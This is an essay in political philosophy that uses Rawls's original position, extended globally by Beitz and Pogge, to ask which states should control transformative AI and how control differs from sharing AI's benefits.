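# Choosing who controls transformative AI from a global original position

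## What is the original position, and what is being distributed?

The original position is a thought experiment in political philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls (1971) asked what rules people would accept for their society if none of them knew what place they would have in it. Rawls had a single country in mind, but Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge later extended the thought experiment to the whole world by hiding people's nationality too. This global version bears on the question of which state or states should control artificial intelligence powerful enough to upset the balance of power between states.

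### The position and the veil

Rawls's thought experiment builds on the social contract, the idea in Locke, Rousseau and Kant that political arrangements are legitimate if free people would agree to them. The people making Rawls's agreement, whom he calls the parties, agree on principles for the basic structure of society, rather than to join a particular state or obey a particular ruler. The basic structure is society's main institutions taken together, such as the constitution, the legal system, property and the organisation of the economy. Rawls starts with these institutions because they shape people's life prospects from birth.

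The parties choose behind a veil of ignorance, which means they do not know their class, wealth, talents, religion or values, or whether they like to take risks. They also do not know how rich their society is or which generation they belong to. They keep their general knowledge, including economics, psychology and how political institutions tend to work. Rawls restricts what they know because people argue for rules that suit them. Someone who knew they were rich might propose that taxes for welfare are unjust, and someone who knew they were poor would probably propose the opposite.

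The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* compares the original position with Locke's social contract, in which everyone knows their own sex, property and rank. Most people could then rationally give up equal political rights to gain the benefits of government, and the result is a constitutional monarchy in which only men with enough property can vote. The rich get these terms because they know their position is strong and can use it.

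Rawls gives a smaller example of the same fault. The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite used game theory to work out a fair division of playing time between two musicians, Matthew and Luke, who disturb each other. Matthew, a trumpeter, would rather both play at once than neither play, while Luke, a pianist, would rather have silence. Matthew can therefore bear a breakdown of the talks better than Luke can, and on Braithwaite's analysis he gets 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls thought this was clearly wrong, because the division follows each man's power to threaten the other, which has nothing to do with fairness. A state with the leading AI programme would be in Matthew's position in any real negotiation.

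The parties behind the veil don't know whether they are Matthew, so they can't bargain for terms that would favor them. Since they all have the same information and reason equally well, they will be convinced by the same arguments, and their agreement will be unanimous. Anyone can therefore carry out the exercise alone, at any time, by using only arguments that don't depend on the hidden facts.

People who do not know their own aims seem to have no basis for preferring one set of rules to another. Rawls's solution is a list of primary goods, which anyone is presumed to want whatever their aims. They are rights and liberties, powers and opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions of self-respect. Rawls uses "powers" to mean the authority that goes with an office or social position, rather than any ability to influence other people, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of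 Philosophy.

The parties want more of these goods rather than less, and they do not envy one another. A party can therefore object to another country's lead in AI only because of what that lead could do to the party's own liberties, opportunities or income, not merely because the other country is ahead.

### The two principles

Rawls argues that the parties would choose two principles. The first gives each person an equal right to the most extensive basic liberties compatible with the same liberties for everyone else. These include the right to vote and hold office, freedom of speech and conscience, personal security, and freedom from arbitrary arrest. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity and improve the prospects of the worst-off group as much as possible. This last requirement is called the difference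 principle.

Suppose one economy gives everyone an income of 10, a second gives the poorest group 12 and the richest 30, and a third gives the poorest 11 and the richest 60. The difference principle favours the second because the poorest do best there, even though incomes are less equal than in the first and the richest get less than in the third.

The first principle has priority over the second. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) explains this with people who seem willing to give up certain political rights for a large economic return. The two principles together do not allow this exchange, except in extenuating circumstances. Society may limit a basic liberty when it conflicts with another, but the resulting system of liberties must be the same for everyone. Rawls also describes a more general conception of justice without this priority, which accepts any inequality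 that benefits everyone. That conception would allow people to give up some political rights for a large enough economic return.

### Why an imaginary agreement should count

No one has ever been in the original position. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract cannot bind anybody, since people owe only what they have actually agreed to. Rawls accepts that the agreement is purely hypothetical, but argues that its force comes from the fairness of its conditions, because principles that people would choose under fair conditions are themselves fair. People already accept most of these conditions when they think about justice. Hardly anyone believes, for example, that a person should be able to tailor the rules to their own case, or that luck of birth should give someone a stronger voice in choosing them. The original position combines such convictions to show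 what follows from them.

Rawls imagines a slaveholder who tells his slaves that slavery produces the greatest average happiness in their society. The slaveholder adds that in the original position he would have chosen the principle of greatest average happiness, even at the risk of turning out to be a slave. Rawls thinks it would be a mistake for the slaves to reply only that they never agreed to this, and that they should reply that people in the original position would not choose that principle. A government that defended its lead in AI by saying that everyone would have consented to it would face the same kind of objection, and could not answer it by pointing out that no such vote took place.

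The argument is only as strong as the case for each condition, and Rawls does not treat the conditions as self-evident. If they led to principles that clashed with people's firmest convictions, such as that religious intolerance is unjust, he would consider revising the conditions as well as the convictions. Someone can therefore accept the original position as a fair test but reject the two principles. Someone can also accept the test for a single society but doubt that it works for the world.

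### Choosing under uncertainty

Even when the parties' aims are clear, they need a rule for choosing between options whose outcomes they cannot foresee. The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is best. The expected-utility rule is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the products for each option, and choose the option with the highest total.

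The two can disagree in very simple cases. Take a choice between a sure 50 and an even chance of 10 or 100, where the numbers measure how good each outcome is for the person choosing. The expected utility of the gamble is

½ × 10 + ½ × 100 = 55,

which is more than 50, so someone who maximises expected utility takes the gamble. Its worst outcome is 10, so someone who follows maximin takes the sure 50. Different odds can change the first of these answers, since the gamble has the higher expected utility only if the chance of getting 100 is above four in nine, or about 44%. They make no difference to maximin, which favours the sure 50 even when the chance of getting 100 is 99%. Rawls argued for maximin as the parties' rule in the original position, while the economist John Harsanyi argued for expected utility, with each party having an equal chance of being anyone.

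### Transformative AI and who controls it

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A very capable system that changed little would not count. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, make the same comparison for artificial general intelligence, which they describe as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. They expect rapid change mainly because of a feedback loop in which AI systems help with AI research, which produces better systems that are still more useful for research. They also report a doubt that the economy would change so quickly, since even the best ideas have to pass through procurement and production before they change anything.

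A state has a decisive strategic advantage if its lead is large enough to let it dominate everyone else. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) adds that the leader could maintain such an advantage indefinitely. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest how a modest lead might become decisive. If two countries follow the same growth path one year apart, the ratio between their economies stays constant when the growth rate is steady, but increases when the growth rate keeps rising. Analysts disagree about whether any lead would become decisive. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could preserve a rival's nuclear deterrent even against superintelligent AI, and others who expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

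The possibility that one state could gain a decisive strategic advantage raises a problem for using Rawls's method. Rawls says that questions of justice arise among people whose powers are similar enough that no one can dominate the rest, and this would no longer be true of states if one had such an advantage. A reasonable reply is that the parties choose terms for a world in which no state has yet gained that advantage, and that the terms should settle, among other things, whether any state may gain it, though this reply is weaker if the terms come too late.

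Control over transformative AI is the power to decide what the most capable systems do, who may use them and against whom. It differs from a decisive strategic advantage, which is a matter of strength. Control is unipolar when one state has it and no other actor can check that state. It is shared when binding terms give several or all states an effective say. A seat on a committee whose advice the leading state could ignore would not be enough. Some arrangements are neither unipolar nor shared. If the United States and China each ran their own systems and deterred each other, each would check the other, but there would be no binding terms and most countries would have no say.

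### Control and benefit

Control over AI is different from a share in what AI produces. Imagine a country with no advanced AI industry of its own that buys cheap, effective medicines designed by an AI system abroad. Its people live longer, but its government has no influence over the system's other uses. The state that controls the system may also use it to design weapons. It may also cut off the medicines during an unrelated dispute, and the buyers can do nothing about it. Conversely, a poor country might have a vote on an international body that licenses the most powerful systems, while its hospitals could not afford what those systems make.

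MacAskill and Moorhouse treat the distribution of power and the distribution of AI's benefits as separate problems. They warn that AI could concentrate almost all global power in a single country, a single company or even one person. Elsewhere in their paper, they discuss how to turn AI into abundance that everyone shares. Sharing that abundance would not solve the problem of concentrated power, since a dominant state could share its wealth and remain dominant.

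Rawls's theory can distinguish authority from income, because they are separate primary goods. In practice, though, Rawls compares people's social positions mainly by income and wealth, on the assumption that people with more authority are generally better off in other ways too. That assumption seems fair within one country. It could be badly wrong across countries in a world with transformative AI, where output might be so large that a country with no control over the AI still had a high income. Comparing countries only by income would then miss that lack of control.

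Whether a distribution of control is just also depends on which of the two principles applies to it. If a say over AI is like the right to vote, it belongs under the first principle, and no amount of cheap medicine can make up for the lack of it. If it is more like authority within an organisation, it belongs under the second, and very unequal control could be just if positions of control were open to all and the arrangement benefited the worst-off as much as possible. Rawls wrote about citizens and offices within a state, and his text does not settle which principle applies to states and AI systems.

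For this problem, Rawls's veil must also hide which country each party belongs to. It already hides how rich and advanced their society is, but the parties know that they all belong to the same society, so none of them has to worry about living in a country that depends on another country's AI. With nationality hidden, every party has to take that possibility seriously, along with the possibility of belonging to the country in the lead. The question is then what terms for control they would accept.

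## Why should the parties not know their nationality?

*A Theory of Justice* deals only briefly with relations between countries. Rawls first has the members of one society, which he assumes is more or less self-sufficient, choose its principles. He then imagines a second meeting, where representatives of states who don't know how large, rich or powerful their own states are choose rules for dealing with one another. Rawls expected them to choose the familiar rules of international law, such as self-determination, non-intervention, keeping treaties and limits on how states may fight wars. None of these rules restricts how much richer one country may become than another.

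Representatives who don't know which state they represent can't favour it. Rawls's critics wanted to go further, with a single agreement among all the world's people in which nobody knows their own nationality. Most of them also expected this agreement to include the difference principle, though that is a separate claim. The philosopher Gillian Brock also hides nationality, but she expects the delegates to choose a guaranteed minimum for everyone instead, as Nath (2010) explains in *The Commitments of Cosmopolitanism*.

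### Natural resources

Beitz (1979), in *Political Theory and International Relations*, gave two arguments for going beyond Rawls. In the one about natural resources, he accepts for the sake of argument that states are self-sufficient and that the parties at the international meeting represent states. A society's material progress depends partly on its members' cooperation and partly on the natural resources in its territory. Societies that never trade have no joint product to divide, but they can still disagree about who should have the oil, farmland and metals that no society made.

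Rawls said that the distribution of natural talents is morally arbitrary, because nobody deserves to be born with a talent. Critics can answer that people don't need a justification for having their talents, or that talents are so much a part of a person that interfering with their use interferes with the person. Beitz takes these answers seriously but thinks that neither applies to natural resources. A pianist's ability is part of the pianist, whereas a diamond deposit stays in the ground until someone takes it. People who take scarce resources also leave others with less, sometimes too little to live on. Beitz therefore considers resources a clearer case of moral arbitrariness than talents.

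The representatives know that resources are scarce and unevenly spread, and that a society's institutions will not work well without enough of them, but they do not know what resources their own territory has. Beitz concludes that they would agree to a resource redistribution principle, which would give each society a fair chance to develop just institutions and an economy able to meet its members' basic needs. Each person would start with an equal claim to the world's resources, and unequal shares would be acceptable only if they most benefited the people who got least. He adds that a society without this assurance might go to war for the resources it needed, and that such a war would not obviously be unjust.

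This argument requires no world economy or world institutions, so it is hard to dismiss as utopian. But it covers only what nature provides, so a country that became rich in other ways could keep everything it made. The argument also matters less if resources have little effect on how well people live. Resource-rich developing countries have tended to grow more slowly than resource-poor ones, perhaps because easy exports weaken the incentive to build industry. In an afterword to the 1999 edition, Beitz describes the evidence on resources and national wealth as unsettled.

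*Political Membership in the Contractarian Defense of Cosmopolitanism* (Ypi, 2008) makes the deeper objection that the value of a resource depends on the political community that uses it. Ypi retells an anecdote from Marx's notes about the people of Cuba, who thought gold was the Spaniards' god. They danced around a basket of their own gold and then threw it into the sea, hoping that the Spaniards would leave with it. Spain had nearly exclusive access to the gold of the New World, but by about 1600 much of its population was close to famine. Ypi blames domestic causes, including an aristocracy that spent its money on castles and jewellery, the persecution of Jews and Moors, and an Inquisition that kept students away from foreign universities. If it takes a political community to turn raw materials into wealth, its members may have a claim to that wealth, and their membership is not arbitrary.

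The objection depends on what "arbitrary" means. Ypi argues against cosmopolitans, who hold that principles of justice apply to all persons whatever their country. She takes them to mean by "arbitrary" that political communities are irrelevant to what people may claim, and her examples are good evidence against that view. The case for hiding nationality needs only the weaker claim that nobody deserves to be born into one community rather than another. A child born in Amsterdam in 1650 had done no more to build the Dutch shipyards than a child born in Seville. Rawls's veil hides people's religion even though religion matters enormously to them, and parties who do not know their nationality can likewise know that political communities matter. They would presumably let communities keep much of what they produce, since people would otherwise have less reason to produce it.

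Ypi thinks cosmopolitans can and should defend global principles of distribution without calling membership arbitrary, because questions about who deserves which resources lead back to how people first acquired them. Under Rawls's method, we leave that history aside and ask what principles people would accept from now on.

### Economic interdependence

Beitz's other argument drops the assumption that states are self-sufficient. Rawls describes society as a cooperative venture for mutual advantage, and his principles divide the benefits and burdens of that cooperation. Beitz thinks this description is too narrow if taken literally. Slaves in an ancient Greek city did not cooperate willingly and may have gained nothing from living there, but questions of justice surely applied to the city. He thinks such questions apply wherever social activity produces benefits or burdens that would not otherwise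 exist.

The world economy meets this condition. Firms invest wherever they expect the best return, inflation in one country spreads to others, and some governments depend so heavily on foreign credit that lenders can almost dictate their policies. Countries also share common rules, such as treaties that limit tariffs and international law that gives each recognised government control over the resources in its territory. Beitz regards these institutions as a kind of constitution for the world economy. If cooperation extends across national borders, the parties cannot assume they all belong to one country and are choosing principles for it, so the veil has to hide their citizenship.

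Beitz gets from there to a global difference principle by using Rawls's own reasoning. Nothing in that reasoning depends on the size of the society, so if the parties would choose the difference principle for one country, they would also choose it for the world. Anyone who rejects the principle within a country can also reject it globally. The global principle would maximise the prospects of the worst-off people in the world, who do not all live in the poorest states. It could therefore require a poor country to reduce inequality among its own citizens, as well as a rich country to send money abroad.

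Beitz needs to show only that trade creates gains and losses, and that some set of rules determines who gets them. He does not have to show that trade harms poor countries. The parties are looking for a principle for judging whether a distribution is fair, so an argument for that principle cannot start by assuming that the present distribution is unfair.

The political philosopher Brian Barry doubted that trade was cooperation of the right kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) quotes him pointing out that trade in pottery and weapons goes back to prehistoric times, but hardly anyone thinks of the Beaker Folk as part of a single cooperative enterprise with their trading partners. Beitz replies that he had in mind the institutions that regulate trade as well as the exchange of goods; the Beaker Folk had no institution like the World Trade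 Organization.

Beitz argues that a country can take part in the world economy without having voluntarily accepted its terms. He gives the example of a poor country with a single export crop. Its government may be legally free to stop trading, but it can't afford to, and a richer partner can get the terms it wants by threatening to buy elsewhere. Such terms have the same fault as Braithwaite's division of the evenings between Matthew and Luke, because they reflect how well each side could do without an agreement.

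Another problem is that if the claims of people abroad depend on interdependence, it seems they should weaken whenever trade declines. In his afterword, Beitz no longer holds that the extent of interaction explains why global principles apply. He starts instead from persons conceived as free and equal, who need some common institutions and cannot avoid having them, and asks what those institutions would have to be like for everyone to accept them. Facts about trade now have the smaller role of showing that the question is practical, since global principles would have almost nothing to regulate in a world with little trade and only rudimentary international law. I think the revised argument is better only for readers who already accept that persons everywhere have equal standing in the choice of global rules, which is part of what Rawls's defenders dispute.

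### Nationality as an accident of birth

In *Realizing Rawls* (1989), Thomas Pogge bases his argument on facts about individuals rather than on trade. He calls nationality "just one further deep contingency", comparable to genetic endowment, race, gender and social class (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). People have a nationality from birth and can rarely escape its effects. Rawls hides the other contingencies from the parties, and Pogge finds no reason in Rawls's theory to treat nationality differently. He concludes that a global order is justified only if its inequalities tend to make the worst social position as good as it could be under any feasible alternative.

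Pogge (1994), in *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples*, points out that being born in Kansas rather than Iowa makes little difference to a person's prospects, while being born in Mexico rather than the United States makes a great deal. He thinks that Americans owe Mexicans a justification for this difference, just as they would if it depended on sex, skin colour or the wealth of one's parents. Pogge is willing to accept the existing borders, but he wants a justification for their effect on people's lives, and in particular for the rule that everything inside a border, including land, minerals and capital, belongs to the people who live there.

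Pogge needs to show not only that nationality is undeserved but also that institutions are responsible for its effects on people. Nobody deserves to be born in a cold climate either, and Rawls says that natural facts are neither just nor unjust, although the way institutions deal with them can be. Pogge argues that there is no natural or neutral way to organise the world economy. Full national ownership of resources is one possible rule among many, and it is at least as demanding on people in poor countries as a tax on resources would be on people in rich ones. The world can also have only one set of global rules at a time, so some people will live under rules they would not have chosen, whichever rules are in force. Algeria can be a religious state while the United States is a liberal democracy, but the world as a whole cannot be organised according to both the Koran and liberal principles.

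Pogge proposes a modest reform. Each country would pay a tax on the resources it chose to extract and on some of its pollution, and the proceeds would go towards ending poverty. He suggests a ceiling of 1% of world product, then about $270 billion a year. A $2 charge on each barrel of crude oil would have raised roughly a sixth of that and added about five cents to the price of a gallon of fuel. If a country refused to pay, the others would recover the money through duties on its exports, so the scheme could work without a world government.

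Besides its economic inequality, Pogge criticizes the present order because members of different peoples lack roughly equal chances to influence the transnational political decisions that shape their lives. He does not develop this point in the article, where he defends only the weaker claim that a theory of global justice must be sensitive to international inequality. Still, this political objection is the part of his view most closely related to the question of who should control AI.

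According to *Constructing global justice* (2012), both philosophers stopped arguing from the global original position, though neither explicitly retracted their earlier arguments. In *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), Pogge argued that rich countries violate a duty not to harm people when they impose institutions that foreseeably and avoidably keep them poor. One can accept that duty without accepting anything in Rawls, and Ypi attributes the change to Pogge's wish for a case that would appeal to people with different moral theories. The change is therefore only weak evidence that he came to think the original argument was wrong. But his later work does not strengthen that argument either, since a duty not to harm people can be defended without a veil.

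People behind a global veil know that they will be members of a particular country as well as of the world, and global and national principles may conflict. *Constructing global justice* also argues that they have no rational way to decide which should take priority. A possible answer from Beitz's book is that principles for a single country count as principles of justice only if they are consistent with just principles for the whole scheme of cooperation. On this view, the parties would settle the global terms first and let countries differ within them.

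### Rawls's Law of Peoples

Rawls did not accept the extension of his theory. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he kept the two separate meetings, and the parties at the international one represent peoples, meaning politically organised societies with their own territories and governments. They do not know how large, rich or powerful their people is, but they know that it has enough resources to maintain decent institutions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the eight principles that Rawls thinks they would endorse. Most restate familiar rules of international law. The others require peoples to honour human rights and to assist peoples whose circumstances prevent them from having a just or decent government.

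The duty of assistance ends once a people can maintain just or decent institutions. After that, other peoples owe it nothing further, however much richer they are. Rawls thought that a country's wealth depends mainly on its political culture and the quality of its institutions, and that assistance should therefore aim at those. A global difference principle would have no cut-off, and Rawls used two examples to argue that this is a mistake.

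Both examples begin with two countries that have the same wealth and population. In one example, the first country decides to industrialise and save more, while the second prefers a more pastoral and leisurely way of life. Some decades later, the first is twice as rich. In the other example, both countries have fast-growing populations and give women equal justice. Women in the first country come to play a larger part in politics and the economy, and its population gradually stops growing. In the second, the population keeps growing because of religious and social values that its women freely hold. The first country again ends up twice as rich. Rawls thinks it would be unacceptable in either case to tax the first country to benefit the second, since each people was free to decide for itself and should accept the results.

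The examples are convincing if we treat each people as a single agent that lives with its own decisions, but less convincing when we consider individuals. Someone born in the pastoral country thirty years after the decision had no part in it and might have preferred the alternative. Within a country, Rawls would not let a child's prospects depend so heavily on whether the child's grandparents liked to save. Pogge (2001), in *Rawls on International Justice*, similarly asks why moral arguments that fail against a domestic difference principle should succeed against a global one. The examples also assume that the two countries start equal, which leaves out cases where one is poor because of what others did to it.

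Pogge's more detailed replies, from 1994, answer an earlier lecture in which Rawls had set out the same basic position. Rawls assumes that a people's only fundamental interest is in the justice of its own institutions. If each people also has even a slight interest in a higher standard of living, a representative who does not know whether their country is rich or poor would favour the resources tax, because a given sum of money does more good in a poor country than in a rich one. This holds whether the representative looks at the worst case or at the average. A slight interest is enough, because a people that cares little about gaining money also cares little about losing it.

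If peoples have no interest in wealth beyond what just institutions require, their representatives should be indifferent between Rawls's principles and a version that includes the tax. Pogge thinks they would still have a reason to prefer the tax, because large inequalities endanger the institutions they want to protect. Governments and firms from rich countries bribe politicians in poor ones, finance their preferred factions and support coups. Rawls's own theory is compatible with this reply, since he accepts that inequality between peoples is unjust when it has unjust effects on the relations between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an inequality so deep that poorer peoples no longer count as equals in negotiating treaties, and a large enough lead in AI could presumably have that effect.

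Rawls also appealed to toleration. Some peoples are not liberal but still respect basic human rights, and he did not want liberal peoples to impose an egalitarian principle on them. Pogge compares this with toleration within a liberal country, which makes room for the Catholic Church but does not reorganise its government along Catholic lines. He also doubts that non-liberal countries would object to the tax, since its chief opponents in practice are rich liberal ones. In *Global Distributive Justice*, Hinsch (2001) argues that principles for distributing wealth between societies must be egalitarian. He allows societies to use different principles among their own members, and these need not all be liberal or egalitarian.

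### Whether justice depends on a shared state

Other philosophers, often called statists, have defended conclusions like Rawls's by pointing to something that citizens of the same state share but people in different states do not. They generally accept that all people have equal moral worth and that rich countries should help to meet basic needs abroad. But they deny that inequality across borders needs the same kind of justification as inequality within a state.

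Michael Blake argues in *Distributive Justice, State Coercion, and Autonomy* (2001) that the relevant difference between citizens and foreigners is coercion. A state forces its citizens to obey its laws on property, contracts and taxes, which limits their ability to run their own lives. It must therefore be able to justify those laws to every citizen, including those who do worst under them. Since the laws largely determine who gets what, the state must also be able to justify how much some citizens get compared to others. Foreigners are not subject to the same laws, so they have no claim to a share comparable to what citizens get, though they do have a claim to the conditions that any person needs to live autonomously.

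Cosmopolitans can accept the principle but dispute the facts, since states use force against foreigners at their borders, and global rules on trade, debt and patents bind people in countries that had little part in writing them. Darrel Moellendorf, whose *Global Inequality Matters* (2009) Nath reviews, argues that people who cannot avoid a set of rules can demand a justification of how those rules treat them, and that this applies to the global economic order. Blake could answer that keeping someone out of a country is very different from governing them through a whole legal system, and that each kind of coercion needs its own justification. This seems right, so coercion across borders does not lead directly to the difference principle. It does support asking whether everyone subject to the coercion could accept the terms, and the veil is one way to find out.

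Thomas Nagel, in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), adds a condition about responsibility. A state coerces its citizens and also acts in their name, so in a sense they jointly author the laws they have to obey. Nagel thinks this combination creates the demand for equal treatment. In a passage Nili quotes in *A Poggean passport for fairness?*, Nagel writes that the existence of sovereign states "is precisely what gives the value of justice its application". He thinks international bodies do not meet the condition because they rest on bargains between governments and do not act in the name of individuals.

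This condition implies that a regime that ruled by force and never claimed to represent its subjects would owe them less than a democracy owes its citizens, though one would expect it to have more to justify to them. Nagel tries to avoid the problem by interpreting the condition broadly, so that even a colonial government counts as acting in its subjects' name if it expects them to uphold its laws. But the World Trade Organization also claims to serve people's interests and expects them to uphold its rules, so the broad interpretation makes it harder to exclude international institutions.

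Samuel Freeman argues instead, in *The Law of Peoples, Social Cooperation, Human Rights, and Distributive Justice* (2006), that a global difference principle would have nothing to apply to and nobody to apply it. The distribution of wealth depends on detailed laws about property, contracts, employment and inheritance, and only a political authority can make these laws and adjust them as circumstances change. There is no world government, and international institutions depend on the legal systems of states, so there is no global basic structure in Rawls's sense.

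Beitz considered a similar objection in 1979. In his view, only permanent obstacles limit what justice can require, and the lack of effective international institutions is an obstacle that can change. If changeable obstacles also limited what justice can require, one could never criticise a country without courts for failing to set them up. He adds that the institutions need not resemble a world state and could instead be a coordinated set of regional bodies.

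Freeman's objection still has some force against the difference principle, because it is hard to say what the principle would recommend if nobody could adjust the relevant laws. The objection has much less force against hiding nationality. People could agree on whether to create a common authority, and some countries do better without one. If the parties knew that they belonged to such a country, they could reject the authority for that reason alone. The veil prevents this, whatever principles the parties choose.

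### Persons or peoples

Pogge argues that Rawls is inconsistent about whom the parties represent at the two meetings. Within a country, Rawls values just institutions for the sake of the individuals who live under them. If the parties who choose a country's principles also had to instruct its delegate to the international meeting, they would tell the delegate to look after everything that matters to the individuals they represent, including their standard of living. They would have no reason to tell the delegate to care only about the justice of the country's institutions.

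Nili defends Rawls on this point. He notes that Rawls considered self-respect perhaps the most important primary good, and that in a just society people's self-respect rests on public recognition of their equal rights rather than on their share of income. Sovereign institutions provide that recognition, so a theorist can treat peoples as the parties and still care ultimately about individuals. Nili claims only that this is a coherent way to read Rawls. He thinks the Law of Peoples still fails because it is too far removed from the actual world. Even as an interpretation, Nili's reading works best for citizens who have some voice in their country's affairs, and it offers little to people whose own government persecutes them.

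The choice also affects the arithmetic. Imagine a world with two peoples, one of 90 million and one of 10 million, and a proposed rule that would give each member of the smaller people a benefit of 3 and cost each member of the larger people 1. A party with an even chance of representing either people would calculate

½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1

and accept the rule. A party with an equal chance of being any person would calculate

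0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.6

and reject it. Maximin takes no account of these odds, but the choice can matter there too, because the worst-off person in the world may belong to a people that is doing well on average.

When choosing who controls AI, parties who represented peoples would see the leading country as a single winner. Parties who represent persons also have to consider that they might be citizens of that country and that its government might turn its AI systems against them. This is a strong reason to have the parties represent persons, as the global original position does. States could still sign the agreement and carry it out, as Beitz allows for his own principles, since they are often better placed to do this than individuals are.

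## Does the argument cover control over AI as well as its benefits?

Beitz and Pogge wrote mainly about wealth. Pogge's resource tax, for example, would send money to people in poor countries without giving them a vote on anything. A state that controls transformative AI has power as well as wealth, and a good argument for sharing wealth may fail as an argument for sharing power.

### How much of a lead in AI is luck

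Beitz's argument about natural resources applies easily to the energy and minerals that AI needs. Data centres use a lot of electricity, and no country made its own rivers, gas fields or sunny deserts, or the minerals used in the hardware. If nothing else went into the most capable systems, a country's lead in AI would be as arbitrary as having a large oil field.

Chips are different, because nearly all their value comes from design and manufacturing. Several countries share this work. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, count the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea as critical to the supply chain. A leading state therefore owes part of its lead to factories abroad. But those countries sold their products at a price they accepted, and most countries supply no such products.

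Talent is harder to classify. Beitz took seriously the reply that a person's abilities are part of that person, but this reply supports the researcher's claim to the talent rather than the state's. A government can't claim that the gifts of mathematicians who happen to live in its territory are part of itself, though it can say that its taxpayers paid for the schools and universities that trained them.

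AI also depends on knowledge that no living person produced. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, trace this knowledge back to the binary logic of Leibniz and Boole. They add that discovery involves luck, as when a stray Petri dish led to penicillin, and that even in organised research programmes no one can know in advance which lines of work will succeed. So two countries could work equally hard on AI and get very different results.

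Beitz thought natural resources were a clear case partly because people who take them leave less for others. Knowledge is different, because a laboratory that uses Boole's logic leaves all of it for everyone else. His argument, as it stands, therefore doesn't extend to knowledge. But control over AI is scarce in the way natural resources are. Many countries can know how to train a powerful model, but at most one can have a decisive strategic advantage, and if a country gains that advantage, the others lose the ability to defend themselves.

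A lead in AI is partly luck and partly work, and nobody could confidently measure the proportions. This matters a good deal for income, because people can plausibly earn a larger share by working for it, but it matters less for power. An engineer who builds a town's only bridge may deserve a large fee, but not the right to decide who may leave the town. The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that superior knowledge gives someone authority over others. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, uses the idea to question whether a superintelligent AI could legitimately govern people, and it applies equally to a state that owns one. Even a state that had earned its entire lead would need further justification for ruling people elsewhere.

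The resource argument also leaves open what kind of claim people have. Someone with a share in an oil field might be entitled to part of the revenue, or to a vote on whether to drill. Beitz's principle is about what people receive, so it supports a claim to revenue more directly than a claim to a vote.

### The claim to benefit

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh begin with the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who invented the obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations, while women and children died in births that the forceps could have made safer. Volvo, by contrast, let other manufacturers use its three-point seat belt without paying royalties. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a moral claim to material benefits from advanced technologies, including AI, not merely to an opportunity to benefit.

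They give five arguments. The human rights and essential goods argument is that people can claim the technology they need for such things as health, food and education, but only until their basic needs are met. The global benefit and squandered potential argument is that those who can do an enormous amount of good at relatively little sacrifice ought to do it. The global tree of knowledge argument is that developers who profit from humanity's accumulated knowledge owe something in return. The other two, which concern circumstances of birth and global economic institutions, are the closest to those of Pogge and Beitz.

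The circumstances-of-birth argument starts from the effect of birthplace on people's lives. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than a child born in a high-income country. It is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own, so more fortunate people, or at least their governments, have a responsibility to reduce this unfairness. Access to technologies such as steam power and electricity strongly influenced which countries became prosperous, and unequal access to AI could entrench the differences. Those who can spread the benefits of AI should therefore do so to give people a fairer start.

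This argument has no cut-off and does not depend on any claim about what caused global inequality. Pogge had to show that institutions were responsible for the effects of nationality, whereas Gabriel and Kasirzadeh need to show only that the inequality is unfair. A critic can therefore agree that it is unfair and still deny that people who did not cause it must correct it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge this disagreement and reply that fairness ordinarily counts as a weighty moral reason. A critic might also ask why rich countries shouldn't just send money. They answer that technology has an unusually large effect on people's opportunities, and that the money is not arriving.

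The global economic institutions argument depends on the purpose of principles of justice, which is to assess the institutions that divide the gains from cooperation and force people to obey their rules. The world economy involves cooperation on a huge scale, has rules backed by sanctions, and profoundly affects people who never chose to join it. If principles of justice apply to a state for these reasons, they also apply to the world economy. Philosophers disagree about how demanding the global principles are, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think the present system fails even the weaker ones. About 650 million people go hungry, and trade rules often protect industries in rich countries while destabilising those in poor ones. Everyone who takes part in an unjust system shares a duty to improve it. The developers of advanced technology profit from the system and are unusually able to help, so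 spreading the benefits of their work is one way to carry out this duty.

In this argument, the claim to AI is partly a claim to a remedy for an unjust world economy, so it would weaken if governments made that economy just by other means. The argument would still be strong today. It also allows that some people, such as developers, may be owed more than others because of their contribution, but it holds that nobody has a right to keep all the benefit.

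Gabriel and Kasirzadeh distinguish this claim to benefit from a right to a say in how a technology is governed. They think such a right probably exists for many advanced technologies, but they do not argue for it. Their five arguments would allow one state to control AI if that state supplied everyone with medicine, education and a share of the profits.

### Earlier uses of the veil

Applying Rawls's veil to AI is an older idea. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, asks which principles AI systems should follow when people disagree about morality. He warns that building one moral doctrine into a powerful technology could lead to domination, even if the doctrine were true, because its supporters would impose it on everyone else. One solution he proposes is to ask what people would choose behind the veil.

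He thinks they would want AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. He suggests more tentatively that they would want opportunities for human control, and that they might require AI to benefit the world's worst-off people before it counted as aligned with human values. His principle of human control is about people's ability to direct machines, so a single government's officials could satisfy it while nobody else had any influence. But his reason for the principle, that people value their autonomy and have their own lives to lead, also seems to count against control by a foreign government.

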